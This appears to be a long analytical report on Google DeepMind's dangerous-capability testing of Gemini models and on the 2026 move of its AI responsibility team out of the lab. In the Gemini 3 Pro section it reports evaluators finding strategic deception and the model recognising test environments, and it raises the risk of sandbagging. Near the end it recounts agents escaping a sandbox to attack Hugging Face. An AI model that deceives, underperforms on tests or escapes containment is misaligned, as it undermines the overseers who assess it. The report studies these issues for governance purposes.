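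The lab ran its full set of CBRN tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and only limited extra tests on the final one. It judged from general capability tests that the two versions were not materially different. That is probably true, but the main CBRN conclusion therefore depends on the lab's judgment about which changes matter.

The change to the CBRN threshold raises a more serious question. Under version 2.0, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold. Google DeepMind at first could not rule out that the model had also reached the CCL, but further analysis convinced the lab that it had not. After seeing Deep Think trigger the alert, the lab rewrote the threshold in September 2025. Two months later, it found that Gemini 3 Pro was below the new alert threshold. Yet Gemini 3 Pro was better than Deep Think at the cloning questions and about as good at the virology ones. So the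 alert seems to have gone away because the rules changed, not because the newer model knew less. Google DeepMind maintained that the new threshold was better calibrated to real-world harm, which may well be right, and it kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

The cyber results improved the most. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. It used an unintended shortcut on two of the 11, but experts counted them because they thought it could probably have solved both properly. The score doesn't show that the model was reliable, because the lab gave it 75 attempts at each challenge and counted one success as a solution. If the attempts were independent, a model that succeeded 1% of the time would still have about a 53% chance of being credited with a solution (1 − 0.99⁷⁵).

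That score took the model over the alert threshold. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was still below the CCL because it completed none of 13 newer challenges, each simulating a whole attack. The lab had commissioned these because it expected the older set to become too easy for models. The results were preliminary, and the lab didn't say how many of the 13 a model would have to complete to reach the CCL.

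To test for manipulation, the lab recruited 610 people online. Some discussed a topic with a chatbot that had instructions to persuade them and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments. Researchers measured changes in people's opinions and in their willingness to donate money or sign a petition. The chatbots were significantly more effective than the flashcards on most measures, but Gemini 3 Pro was not significantly more effective than Gemini 2.5 Pro. In separate simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, even without instructions to persuade. The lab found no evidence that this made the model more persuasive, and concluded that it was not near the alert threshold.

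The lab tested machine-learning research skills with five tasks from RE-Bench, whose problems each take human engineers several hours. The model had 16 two-hour attempts at each task. It scored about twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on two tasks and about the same on the others, which left its total well below the alert threshold. The lab inferred that a model this far from automating research could not yet substantially accelerate it either.

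Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 tests of situational awareness and 1 of 4 tests of stealth, too few to reach the misalignment levels that then applied. But outside evaluators found that it had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google DeepMind accepted that users might occasionally encounter such deception, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model wasn't good enough at hiding what it was doing. That reasoning will weaken as models get better at hiding what they do.

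The lab also found transcripts in which the model recognized that it was in an artificial environment. During training, it once wrote "My trust in reality is fading". This is a problem for every test described here, because a model that detects it is being tested could deliberately do badly. The lab looked for such behavior and found no examples.

The report ends with the decision to release the model, which Google "reviewed and approved" through its "internal decision making processes". It does not name the people or body responsible.

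### The late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had been slower to publish such results for the previous generation. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, without a model card, the document that normally summarizes a model's abilities and safety tests. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) identified three sets of promises that the company appeared to have broken. Google made them at the White House in July 2023, under a G7 code of conduct that October, and at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. The White House pledge covered the results of dangerous-capability evaluations, as far as companies could responsibly disclose them.

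Google DeepMind replied in early April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, said that this was an "experimental" release to collect feedback and that a model card would follow with the finished product, according to TIME. The model may have been unfinished, but Google had already made it available to all of the Gemini chatbot's free users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions.

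Google published the first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro on April 16, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety tests. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that an AI governance expert called the card "meager" and "worrisome". On April 28 Google published a 17-page update that included results from specific evaluations and mentioned outside testers without naming them.

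A longer technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), concluded that the model had reached no CCL. For example, it could give detailed technical knowledge on biological, radiological and nuclear subjects, but no Gemini model could consistently or completely get someone past the key bottlenecks. But it was the first Gemini model to reach the cyber alert threshold, according to the later report on Gemini 3 Pro. So for about a month, the public was using a model close enough to a CCL to trigger Google's own warning, without a detailed account of its tests.

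On August 29, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter that the activist group PauseAI published. They asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety evaluations on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model (Nolan 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

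PauseAI's background document, *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, relied on two of the promises from Seoul. One was to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". The other was to explain how, if at all, governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks.

Google DeepMind denied breaking its commitments and said that its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers". UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. The company told TIME that the other testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that it had given the institute access only after the public release.

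The complaint about lateness is weaker than the one about outside testers. The promises to report publicly set no deadline, at least as the critics quoted them, and Google said it had tested the model itself before the release. PauseAI accused the company of violating only "the spirit" of the promise to assess risks first. On outside testing, reporters asked Google directly in April whether governments had tested the model, and it gave a clear answer only in August. The institute's work also came too late to affect the decision to release the model on March 25.

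Google did better with Gemini 3 Pro. It published the model card and safety results when it released the model, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted, and later said it had given the AI Security Institute early access. But it did not make this a rule. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind says it will "aim to" share information with governments if a model at a CCL poses a serious risk that the lab has not mitigated, but it does not commit to publishing test results by the time the public can use a model.

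## Google DeepMind's closer integration into Google, April to August 2026

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's testing rules is dated April 17, 2026. Ten days later, news broke that Google had agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks. Over the next three months, Google missed its deadlines for a new flagship model and lost several well-known researchers. In early August, it changed Google DeepMind's leadership and told staff that some teams would move into Google's corporate organization. It transferred the AI responsibility team a few weeks later.

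Alex Turner recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Pichai once refused Hassabis's request for DeepMind to have a separate legal structure with a semi-independent board. Google merged the lab with Brain in 2023, but the researchers stayed on separate continents, which complicated decisions, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026).

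### The Pentagon agreement

The agreement allows the Defense Department to use Gemini for any lawful government purpose, as Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

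In February 2025 Google removed its 2018 prohibitions on weapons and certain kinds of surveillance from its AI Principles, which would have made such a contract harder to sign. Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change and, according to Turner, later told staff that the principles hadn't changed. Turner says the remaining test is whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. He objects that Google can't weigh the harms of a contract if it never learns what the military does with the model.

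Turner, a research scientist, had spent more than two years on the lab's AI safety team when he resigned in June, citing the agreement. His July 15 essay is the most detailed inside account of the opposition to the agreement. In February he had organized a petition asking Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to resist a deal of this kind, and about 250 employees signed. Dean then signed a legal brief by AI professionals in support of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. Senior managers kept assuring Turner that Google wouldn't agree to "all lawful use" of its models.

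Turner didn't believe them and wrote a 25-page counterproposal. It would have ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and the profiling of people who weren't specific targets, while allowing uses such as missile defense. A seven-member review body under the chief scientist would have advised on contracts, with two seats held by Google Cloud, which sells to the military. The body could have delayed a contract by no more than ten days. Pichai could have overruled it, but Google would have had to disclose his doing so to its AI employees in a yearly report.

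Hassabis told Turner to have two senior members of the lab's policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them referred him to more junior colleagues, who seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. Google signed the agreement before he got one. Turner never learned why the evaluation stalled, and he acknowledges that there may have been a legitimate reason.

Turner was campaigning against the agreement and saw only part of what happened. He's a good source on his own messages and meetings, but he had to guess what executives told one another. For example, he infers that Dean never threatened to quit, because he would have expected a threat to win at least some binding restrictions. According to Turner, the contract's restrictions don't bind the military because they are worded only as things it "should not" do with Gemini. Andreas Kirsch, another research scientist at the lab,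 publicly called the restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

Hundreds of Google employees also signed a letter to Pichai about the military's use of Gemini. Nolan reports more than 580 signatures and places the letter after the agreement. Turner says he and over 600 others signed one just before the news broke. If they mean the same letter, Turner is probably right about the timing, since he signed it.

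Few people are known to have resigned over the agreement. By mid-July, Turner knew of only one other person who had, René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Google's Android operating system. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* describes "multiple employees" who publicly gave the agreement as their reason for leaving. Staff in London also began a union campaign in May.

The agreement may also have made testing before release more important. One way to catch a deceptive model is to have trained people check its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Turner argues that Google's staff can't do this on a classified network cut off from the company's systems, and that the military won't, by default, have people trained to do it. He is partly guessing at the technical setup. If he is right, Google has to rely more on what its evaluators learn before it hands over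 a model, because it can't watch for problems afterwards.

### A late model and lost researchers

Google briefly led the industry in November 2025 with Gemini 3, but by the following summer it was behind again. It unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised to release it in June. It missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in early August. Micah Hill-Smith, whose company Artificial Analysis compares AI models, told Nolan that Google's best released model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs.

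Three of the lab's engineers blamed the delays on Google's failure to prioritize coding. One said the company had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while its rivals worked on coding and agents. A Google spokesperson acknowledged the company needed to improve in both areas and said its teams were working on it.

Internal tests had shown the new model lagging in areas such as coding, and Google had delayed it by two months, Cai reported in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*. The Reuters report was based partly on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development. Some of them described a shortage of computing power and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders. Others said Google's bureaucracy made it slower than its rivals to release models. Safety reviews could be part of that bureaucracy,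 but neither Cai nor Nolan reported that anyone blamed the reviews for the delay.

Google co-founder Sergey Brin pressed the lab to move faster. In April he spoke to hundreds of employees at a meeting, and he used his influence to steer resources toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help. Progress on this would have brought Gemini closer to the Frontier Safety Framework's thresholds for machine-learning research.

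In one week in June, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left Google for OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, also joined Anthropic. David Silver had left earlier in the year to start a company that raised $1.1 billion.

Employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including aggressive recruitment by rivals and frustration at being behind. Some people wanted shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out. Google replied that talent moves regularly between technology companies.

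### The leadership changes of August 5

On August 5 Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He kept his job leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai. He oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, and the teams responsible for the Gemini app and for outside developers, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, messages to staff from Pichai and Hassabis that Google published that day.

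Kavukcuoglu already ran much of this. He had overseen Gemini's development for more than a year, and in 2025 Pichai also made him Google's chief AI architect, to build Gemini into the company's products. He now reports only to Pichai and no longer to Hassabis, as Constantin (2026) noted in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*.

A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on the lab's major decisions. The statement, as Cai relayed it, does not specify whether he can overrule the Launch Review forum, which approves model releases. If he can, the executive responsible for building Gemini can also decide whether it is safe enough to release.

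Dean left on the same day after 27 years at Google. He and Sanjay Ghemawat, another longtime Google engineer, were starting a public benefit corporation (a business with a stated social purpose) to speed up discoveries in science and engineering. Google is a founding investor. Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with Dean and Shazeer, left too, so Kavukcuoglu was the only Gemini co-lead still at the company.

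Dean had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner had criticized him for staying after the Pentagon agreement. Turner later updated his essay to say that Dean had honored the pledge by leaving, but acknowledged that no public information linked the departure to the agreement. Google said that Dean's departure and Hassabis's new role were unconnected.

Neither Pichai nor Hassabis mentioned the lab's safety or responsibility teams in the published messages. Pichai wrote about accelerating the company's work and staying at the frontier. Hassabis wrote that people had to get the next steps right "to ensure this all goes well for humanity", but he didn't say who at the lab would be responsible for that. When Google announced the lab's merger with Brain in 2023, Pichai promised that the new unit would build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly".

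This omission is only weak evidence of Google's priorities. The messages were short and mostly about executives, and they left out most of the lab's other support functions. They don't show whether Google had already decided to move the AI responsibility team.

### Competing accounts of the shake-up

Google presented the change as Hassabis's choice, saying he wanted time for science and the long-term effects of AI and had been handing Gemini and consumer products to Kavukcuoglu for a year. It did not attribute the new leadership to the model's delay. A spokesperson told Nolan that the lab would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and denied that power was shifting from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California. Hassabis and much of the lab's leadership would stay in London.

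Three of the lab's engineers said it was losing its independence. They pointed out that Google hadn't appointed a new chief executive for the lab, only a senior vice president who worked in Mountain View. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend" and said many people were upset about losing "some of the separation from Alphabet". Another said Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside* summarizes similar accounts from a dozen people familiar with the company, who said control was moving to California as Google tried to make money from Gemini.

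Both accounts could be true. Hassabis may have wanted a different job, and Google may have used the opportunity to integrate the lab more closely. Google's statement about research autonomy doesn't rule this out, because a lab can choose its own research while the parent company takes over its budgets, policy work and staffing.

Some people at Google welcomed closer ties. Senior leaders in the cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu to ease disputes with the lab over scarce AI chips, according to Cai. But staff under the departing leaders had often been free to do research unrelated to Gemini, and Google didn't immediately say what would happen to their projects. Some feared the lab would become less able to resist commercial pressure.

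The Pentagon agreement suggests that this resistance was already limited. Google signed it while Hassabis was still chief executive, and if Turner has read the terms correctly, it contains no binding limits on weapons or surveillance. Turner concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Still, employees who hoped that a more separate lab would protect its ethical commitments had gained little by August.

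### Teams move into corporate Google

At a meeting of the whole lab on August 6, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu told staff that several nontechnical teams were moving out of Google DeepMind and into Google's corporate reporting structure, two people told Cai. The leaders also said day-to-day work would stay the same. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the structural changes.

Cai did not name the teams. The description would fit functions such as human resources and policy, which large companies often run centrally. Google's central policy staff work in global affairs, which later received the AI responsibility team, so any policy team that moved probably went there. The Straits Times reported that Simon Bouton, the executive who oversaw the lab's operational staff, was also about to leave and planned to join a London startup.

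It's unclear whether the leaders already had the AI responsibility team in mind. "Nontechnical" is an odd description of a group that probably includes chemists and software engineers, though an executive might use it for everyone who doesn't build models. Blueprint for Free Speech, summarizing the Wall Street Journal's story, describes the team's transfer as part of a "broader integration" of the lab with the rest of Google. The transfer was therefore probably part of the same reorganization as the moves staff heard about on August 6.

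No published evidence shows that the leadership change caused the team's transfer, or that Kavukcuoglu asked for it. Google was under pressure to release models faster, which could have given it a reason to want less demanding tests. But a company that was centralizing its support functions might have moved the team even if its models had been on time.

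## The announcement of August 2026 and what Google promised

Google told its staff about the AI responsibility team's transfer in an internal email, and the public learned of it from Erin Woo's report in the Wall Street Journal. Woo's story appeared by August 27, 2026, when Shopifreaks summarized it. The summary came three weeks after the staff meeting about moving nontechnical teams.

Blueprint for Free Speech wrote that the transfer would happen "next week", probably the week of August 31, which fits the planned date of early September. In the messages Pichai and Hassabis sent on August 5, Hassabis had mentioned "great progress" on new models including Gemini 4. So the testers were due to change managers while the lab was developing the next major model they would have to test.

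Quartz, a business news site, followed up the Journal's story. On August 30, the Russian technology site iXBT published assurances from Helen King, the team's leader, which it took from a summary on the website Let's Data Science. The assurances apparently came from the Quartz article. Because they passed through three publications and a translation, their general sense is more reliable than their exact wording.

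Different accounts could give readers quite different impressions of the move. Blueprint for Free Speech and Shopifreaks reported that Google had refused some employees' requests to change teams but left out King's assurances, while iXBT reported only the assurances. In the statement the Journal quoted, Google disagreed with its staff about the effects of the move but didn't deny the move itself.

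### What moved and what stayed

Google planned to move the whole team of about 90 people. King was presumably going too, since she spoke for the team's future work.

Only Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* names the safety teams staying in DeepMind. It lists teams for model behavior, privacy and security. The article is an unsigned digest that looks machine-written, so it is weak evidence, but the list is plausible. Blueprint for Free Speech also mentions research teams that would remain in the lab, and "model behavior" would fairly describe some of Gemini Safety's work.

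| Work | Where it was to be after the move | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing models for CBRN risks | Global affairs | Blueprint for Free Speech, Shopifreaks, iXBT |
| Studying chatbots' psychological effects on users | Global affairs | Blueprint for Free Speech, Shopifreaks, iXBT |
| Model behavior, privacy and security | Google DeepMind | Daily News only |
| Testing models for cyberattack skills | Unclear | DIGITIMES reported staff concern about spotting cybersecurity threats, but not who runs the tests |

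If the list is right, Google separated the people who test whether a model is dangerous from many of the people who make it safer. Teams in the lab would probably add most of the safeguards the Frontier Safety Framework calls for, in response to test results that now come from global affairs.

The uncertainty about cyberattack testing matters because Gemini 3 Pro had come closest to a critical level in that area. "Security" in the Daily News list could mean testing whether a model can break into other people's computers, or equally, protecting Google's own computers from break-ins. The published accounts also don't mention the framework's tests for machine-learning research or misalignment. Other teams may always have been responsible for some of these tests.

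### Google's reason for the move

Google told the Journal that many of its teams work on AI safety and responsibility. It said that putting the responsibility teams closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products".

The published statement doesn't identify the other teams. Trust and safety is the most likely candidate. It was already part of global affairs in early 2024, according to WIRED's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*. King and Laurie Richardson, the head of trust and safety, also co-wrote the foreword to Google's 2026 progress report on responsible AI (AI Magazine, 2026).

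Being in the same organization could make such cooperation easier. If trust and safety staff saw fraudsters using Gemini in a new way, they could help King's team design a test for it before the next release. If testers found a worrying skill, they could tell the people watching for abuse what to look for. But King and Richardson had worked together from different parts of the company, so Google didn't strictly need a transfer to get these benefits.

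Google said it moved its Responsible AI teams into the lab in April 2024 to bring them closer to the developers. In its 2026 statement, it didn't explain why that closeness had become less important. Google may have decided that its tests were established enough to run from outside the lab, or that it needed more consistent rules across its products. It may also have been centralizing the lab's support functions and found a reason for the team's move afterwards.

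### Helen King's assurances

King gave five assurances about the team's future, according to iXBT:

1. The focus of its work would not change.
2. It would keep its access to Google DeepMind.
3. It would keep its access to computing infrastructure.
4. It would keep the same number of staff.
5. Publishing its research outside Google would remain important, and the team would have support for doing so.

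Daily News also reported the promise about computing power, which is the easiest one to check from inside the company. It matters a good deal, because a team short of computing power would have to give a model fewer attempts at each test.

"Access to Google DeepMind" could mean access to the unreleased models, to the developers' plans, or to both. Testers may learn about the plans as much from meetings and casual conversation as from documents, so Google could easily keep giving them the models while they gradually heard less about the plans.

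The staffing promise, as reported, covers the number of people but not their skills. If global affairs replaced a departing chemist with a policy specialist, the team would be the same size but worse at testing for chemical weapons. King's promise about the team's focus makes such a replacement less likely.

King's reported comments about publication are encouraging, but they don't give the team a right to publish. They don't specify who approves a paper or what happens if its findings embarrass the company. Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru began over the approval of a paper.

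King knows the team's work as well as anyone, but she can't keep all these promises alone. Google DeepMind, which Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs, controls the unreleased models and much of the information about them. Global affairs would presumably control the team's budget. King was also trying to reassure people she would still lead after the transfer, so she had reason to emphasize what would stay the same. No published account includes a similar promise from Kavukcuoglu or Kent Walker, the head of global affairs.

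### The staff's objections

Shopifreaks reported that some members of the team told their managers the move would weaken the team's independence and leave it knowing less about what the Gemini developers were building. According to Blueprint for Free Speech, staff feared that less access to the developers' work would make it harder to ask the right research questions.

This problem would arise before any test began. Suppose developers were training a model to watch live video of a laboratory bench and correct the user's technique. Testers who didn't know this might give the model the usual written chemistry questions and correctly report that its answers had barely improved. They would have missed the new skill, even with full access to the model and all the computing power they wanted.

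The published accounts give less detail about the objection over independence. They don't specify whether staff expected pressure to soften their findings, restrictions on what they could study or delays in publishing. Staff were predicting what would happen once global affairs managed them, and the accounts don't describe any case in which it had already interfered with the team's work.

It's hard to tell how many people shared these worries. iXBT refers to "several" employees and the other accounts to "some". The Journal drew partly on an internal message board, where people unhappy about a decision tend to write more than those who don't mind it. But some employees also took their objections to managers, which is a more serious step than complaining to colleagues online.

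Others asked to transfer from the team to research groups that were staying in Google DeepMind, and Google turned them down. Blueprint for Free Speech attributes the requests to alarm about the move, though some of these employees may also have had other reasons, such as wanting to stay in a research lab for their careers. Neither Blueprint nor Shopifreaks gives a number, but Blueprint's wording suggests that Google refused everyone who asked, while Shopifreaks' wording leaves open whether some people succeeded.

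Google's reasons for the refusals aren't public. The company may have wanted to keep the team intact, because losing its chemists or biologists just before a major release would have damaged the testing that King had promised to continue. But employees who couldn't move within Google could still resign. The company had already lost several prominent researchers that summer, and Daily News mentions fears that more people would leave.

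### Reaction outside Google

Most of the published response came from news sites and newsletters that summarized the story and added little. None of them quotes a named outside expert on the transfer.

Blueprint for Free Speech, the one advocacy group among them, linked the move to growing anxiety about AI systems that can hack. It cited a general warning by Mrinank Sharma, a former Anthropic safety researcher, that AI is developing faster than humans can control it. The group doesn't report any comment by Sharma on Google's decision.

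It also pointed to OpenAI's report, released the same week, on an attack by the company's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents had built a message board to exchange information, although OpenAI hadn't enabled communication between them. Some then broke out of an environment meant to keep them off the internet, and 700 joined the attack. The incident was unrelated to Google's reorganization, but it made the staff's concern about spotting cybersecurity threats in new models look more urgent.

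### Questions Google hasn't answered

Google has not announced who King's new manager is. She might report to Walker or to someone further down, such as Richardson. The reporting line affects what happens when testers and developers disagree. While the team was in Google DeepMind, both groups presumably worked under Kavukcuoglu, who could settle an argument about whether a model needed another month of testing. After the transfer, the first executive with authority over both is probably Pichai. Few such arguments are likely to reach him, so the outcome depends largely on whether managers in global affairs are willing to argue the testers' case to the lab.

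It is also unclear whether King's assurances are written rules or only statements of intent. A written agreement could specify how long before a release the testers receive a model, which versions they get and who can overrule them. The Frontier Safety Framework doesn't cover these points, and Google can revise it.

It is also unclear whether King still co-chairs Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council. The Google DeepMind page that names her as co-chair is undated and still gives her old title. If she kept the position, the testers would still have a leader with a formal role in the lab's internal reviews. Otherwise, they would have to rely more on the goodwill of former colleagues.

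The dated accounts all appeared before the transfer, so they can't show whether Google completed it on time or whether the team kept the access King had promised.

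## Does the new reporting line weaken risk evaluation?

A reporting line affects evaluators mainly through their managers, who set budgets, decide on promotions and defend the team when a test result is unwelcome. Staff on the AI responsibility team feared that the move would leave them with less independence and less knowledge of what the Gemini developers were building. The worry about access is harder to answer than the one about independence, which applies almost as much to the team's old position inside Google DeepMind.

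### The argument from interest

The case that global affairs will compromise the team's independence goes roughly like this:

1. Global affairs represents Google to governments.
2. Evidence that a Gemini model could help someone make a weapon makes that job harder.
3. The organization people work in shapes what they study and how they report it.
4. So the team will gradually look less hard for such evidence, or describe it more mildly.

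Global affairs represents Google to governments, and alarming evidence doesn't always make that harder. A lobbyist would much rather tell a minister that Google found a dangerous capability and blocked it before release than explain a danger the company missed. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) points out that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. An attack carried out with Gemini's help could do far more damage. So global affairs has some reason to want thorough tests, but less reason to want Google to publish evidence of a danger it can't yet fix, or a finding that supports a law it opposes. Policy staff might even gain from exaggerating a danger, for instance if they were arguing for rules that would burden smaller competitors.

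There is reasonable evidence from elsewhere that organizations shape their members' findings. Internal auditors are supposed to be independent of senior management, but Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, writes that managers often find informal ways to influence them. The AI responsibility team doesn't have even that formal independence. Evaluators can feel pressure to soften a finding without being told to, because they see which projects get money and which colleagues get promoted.

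The best reply is that Google DeepMind has its own interest in releasing models. Schuett warns that people who evaluate a model they built may play down worrying results because they have strong incentives to develop and deploy it quickly. Even testers outside the development team worked for the same lab. Its new head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was also responsible for Gemini's development and had a flagship model that was behind schedule. A manager in global affairs probably wouldn't miss any targets by telling him that a test needs another month. Distance from the developers can therefore make evaluators more independent, even though global affairs isn't neutral.

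The lab already had policy interests before the move, and Helen King's testers had colleagues whose job was to speak to governments. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons*, published in July 2026, quotes King alongside Owen Larter, the lab's senior director of frontier AI policy and global affairs.

A lab and lobbyists would probably distort risk evaluation in different ways. A lab in a hurry gains most from a quick test or from launching despite a bad result. Lobbyists gain less from an earlier launch but care a great deal about what governments and the press hear. If so, the move reduces pressure on the release decision and increases pressure on what Google publishes. This is a guess from incentives, but outsiders can check part of it by comparing how much detail Google gives about its tests before and after the move.

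### The argument from access

Evaluators choose tests based on what they expect a model can do, and they learn much of that from its developers. People outside the lab tend to hear about a model's new skills later, or not at all, so they design worse tests and may not realize it.

The last step is the most troubling because evaluators can complain if Google refuses them a model, but not if it withholds a feature they have never heard of. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) reports a similar criticism of risk management in other industries: people who oversee risk-takers may not recognize that they see only what the risk-takers choose to show them.

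Google argued for closeness to the models when it reorganized in 2024. If closeness was worth a reorganization, Google gave something up by moving the team out of DeepMind in 2026. But the two decisions are less inconsistent than they look, because Google was also expanding its AI testing in trust and safety in 2024 and never treated closeness to the developers as necessary for all testing.

A defender of the move can reply that access depends on permissions and habits, which Google can extend across any internal boundary. Outside evaluators have made important findings without working beside the developers, such as Gemini 3 Pro's tendency toward strategic deception. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic promised third-party evaluators permanent access like that of its own employees, and that OpenAI committed to do the same. Demis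 Hassabis called the direction right but said the details still needed work. If a lab can give such access to another organization's staff, Google can give it to its own. Some distance may even help, because testers who know what the developers intend a model to do may test mostly for that, while attackers will try anything.

This shows that Google can preserve the team's access, but not that it will. The team may be allowed to attend meetings but might not be invited, and busy developers have less reason to brief people who no longer share their managers. The added distance also brings little benefit beyond some independence from the lab. The access argument is therefore the stronger of the two, and King's assurance that the team would keep its access to the lab is probably the most important one she gave.

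### The three lines of defense

Other industries have long had to decide how far to separate the people who take risks from the people who check those risks. Many use the three lines of defense model, which became much more popular after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. The first line makes the product and manages its risks from day to day. The second line provides expert help to the first, but also monitors and challenges it. The third line is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two and reports to the board of directors instead of to management. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who had heard of the model said their organization followed it.

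Schuett described how AI companies could apply the three lines of defense model. Research leads, product managers and the executives above them would form the first line. Risk management, legal and compliance staff would form the second. Big technology companies already had internal auditors for the third, although he thought these auditors often neglected the risks of AI to society. Google hasn't described its risk evaluation team in these terms, so the table assigns Google's groups to lines based on what each group does.

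| Line | Job | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Build the model and manage its risks | Gemini's developers, in Google DeepMind | Gemini's developers, in Google DeepMind |
| Second | Help the developers and challenge them | AI responsibility team, in Google DeepMind | AI responsibility team, in global affairs |
| Third | Check both and report to the board | Alphabet's internal auditors | Alphabet's internal auditors |

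Before the move, the team challenged developers from inside their own organization. Critics of the model have blamed this kind of closeness for past failures in finance, where people overseeing risk worked too near the profit-seekers and adopted their attitudes. The move gave the team a separate chain of managers, which is closer to what those critics wanted. The team doesn't count as internal audit under either arrangement, because it runs the tests itself and global affairs is part of management.

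The model therefore gives the move some support, but a lot depends on where in global affairs the team ends up. Compliance is a standard part of the second line, while lobbying isn't part of any of the three. In 2022, Google put its Responsible Innovation reviewers into the compliance office, whose job was to check on the rest of the company. A similar position would suit the AI responsibility team fairly well. If its managers instead come from public policy, the team will still report to people with a stake in its results.

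Schuett might not approve of either arrangement. He advised AI companies against giving this oversight role to their safety, ethics, policy or governance teams, because such teams rarely see managing risk as their job. He preferred that companies expand their existing risk management teams under a chief risk officer.

There is also little evidence that the model reduces risk, and Schuett found no high-quality studies of the question. It failed to prevent past scandals and crises, although the companies involved may have applied it badly. The model is useful for describing who checks whom, but not for predicting whether Google's tests will get better or worse.

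### What studies of responsible-AI staff found

Research on people who do this kind of work inside companies offers some support to both sides. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former responsible-AI staff at technology companies, and watched about 40 hours of talks, conferences and webinars. They contacted more than 150 people, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice, so those who took part may not be typical.

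Interviewees said product managers held the real power because they controlled each project's time and money. Product teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained a model, when any serious change would threaten the launch date. One former engineer said that sometimes "no VP is willing to advocate for our team" when the team got in the way of a launch. This supports Google's case, because a team with a powerful executive behind it may achieve more than one that sits nearer the developers without such a backer. Kent Walker, the head of global affairs, could be that executive if he were willing to use some of his influence to delay a model.

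The interviews are also evidence against the move. Staff got things done through personal relationships with engineers, and frequent reorganizations disrupted those relationships. An intern whose team had three bosses in three months lacked access to institutional knowledge that would have helped him avoid repeating old projects. Google moved the AI responsibility team as a whole, so its members kept their relationships with one another. The relationships most at risk were those with the Gemini developers, which were the ones staff worried about.

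*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems across a much larger body of research, 161 studies of people working in industry published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mentioned that companies often gave responsible-AI work a lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to work within schedules and budgets that developers or product teams set, and some could do only superficial evaluations as a result. A budget outside the developers' control might help.

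Deng and colleagues also found that staff could win more resources by pointing to current or future regulation, particularly in companies with established legal and compliance departments. Global affairs includes such functions, so the team may find it easier there to justify the cost of a test. But practitioners in several studies feared that their work was turning into box-ticking. The same could happen to a dangerous-capability evaluation if the team kept running a test because a rule required it, long after models had become too capable for the results to be informative.

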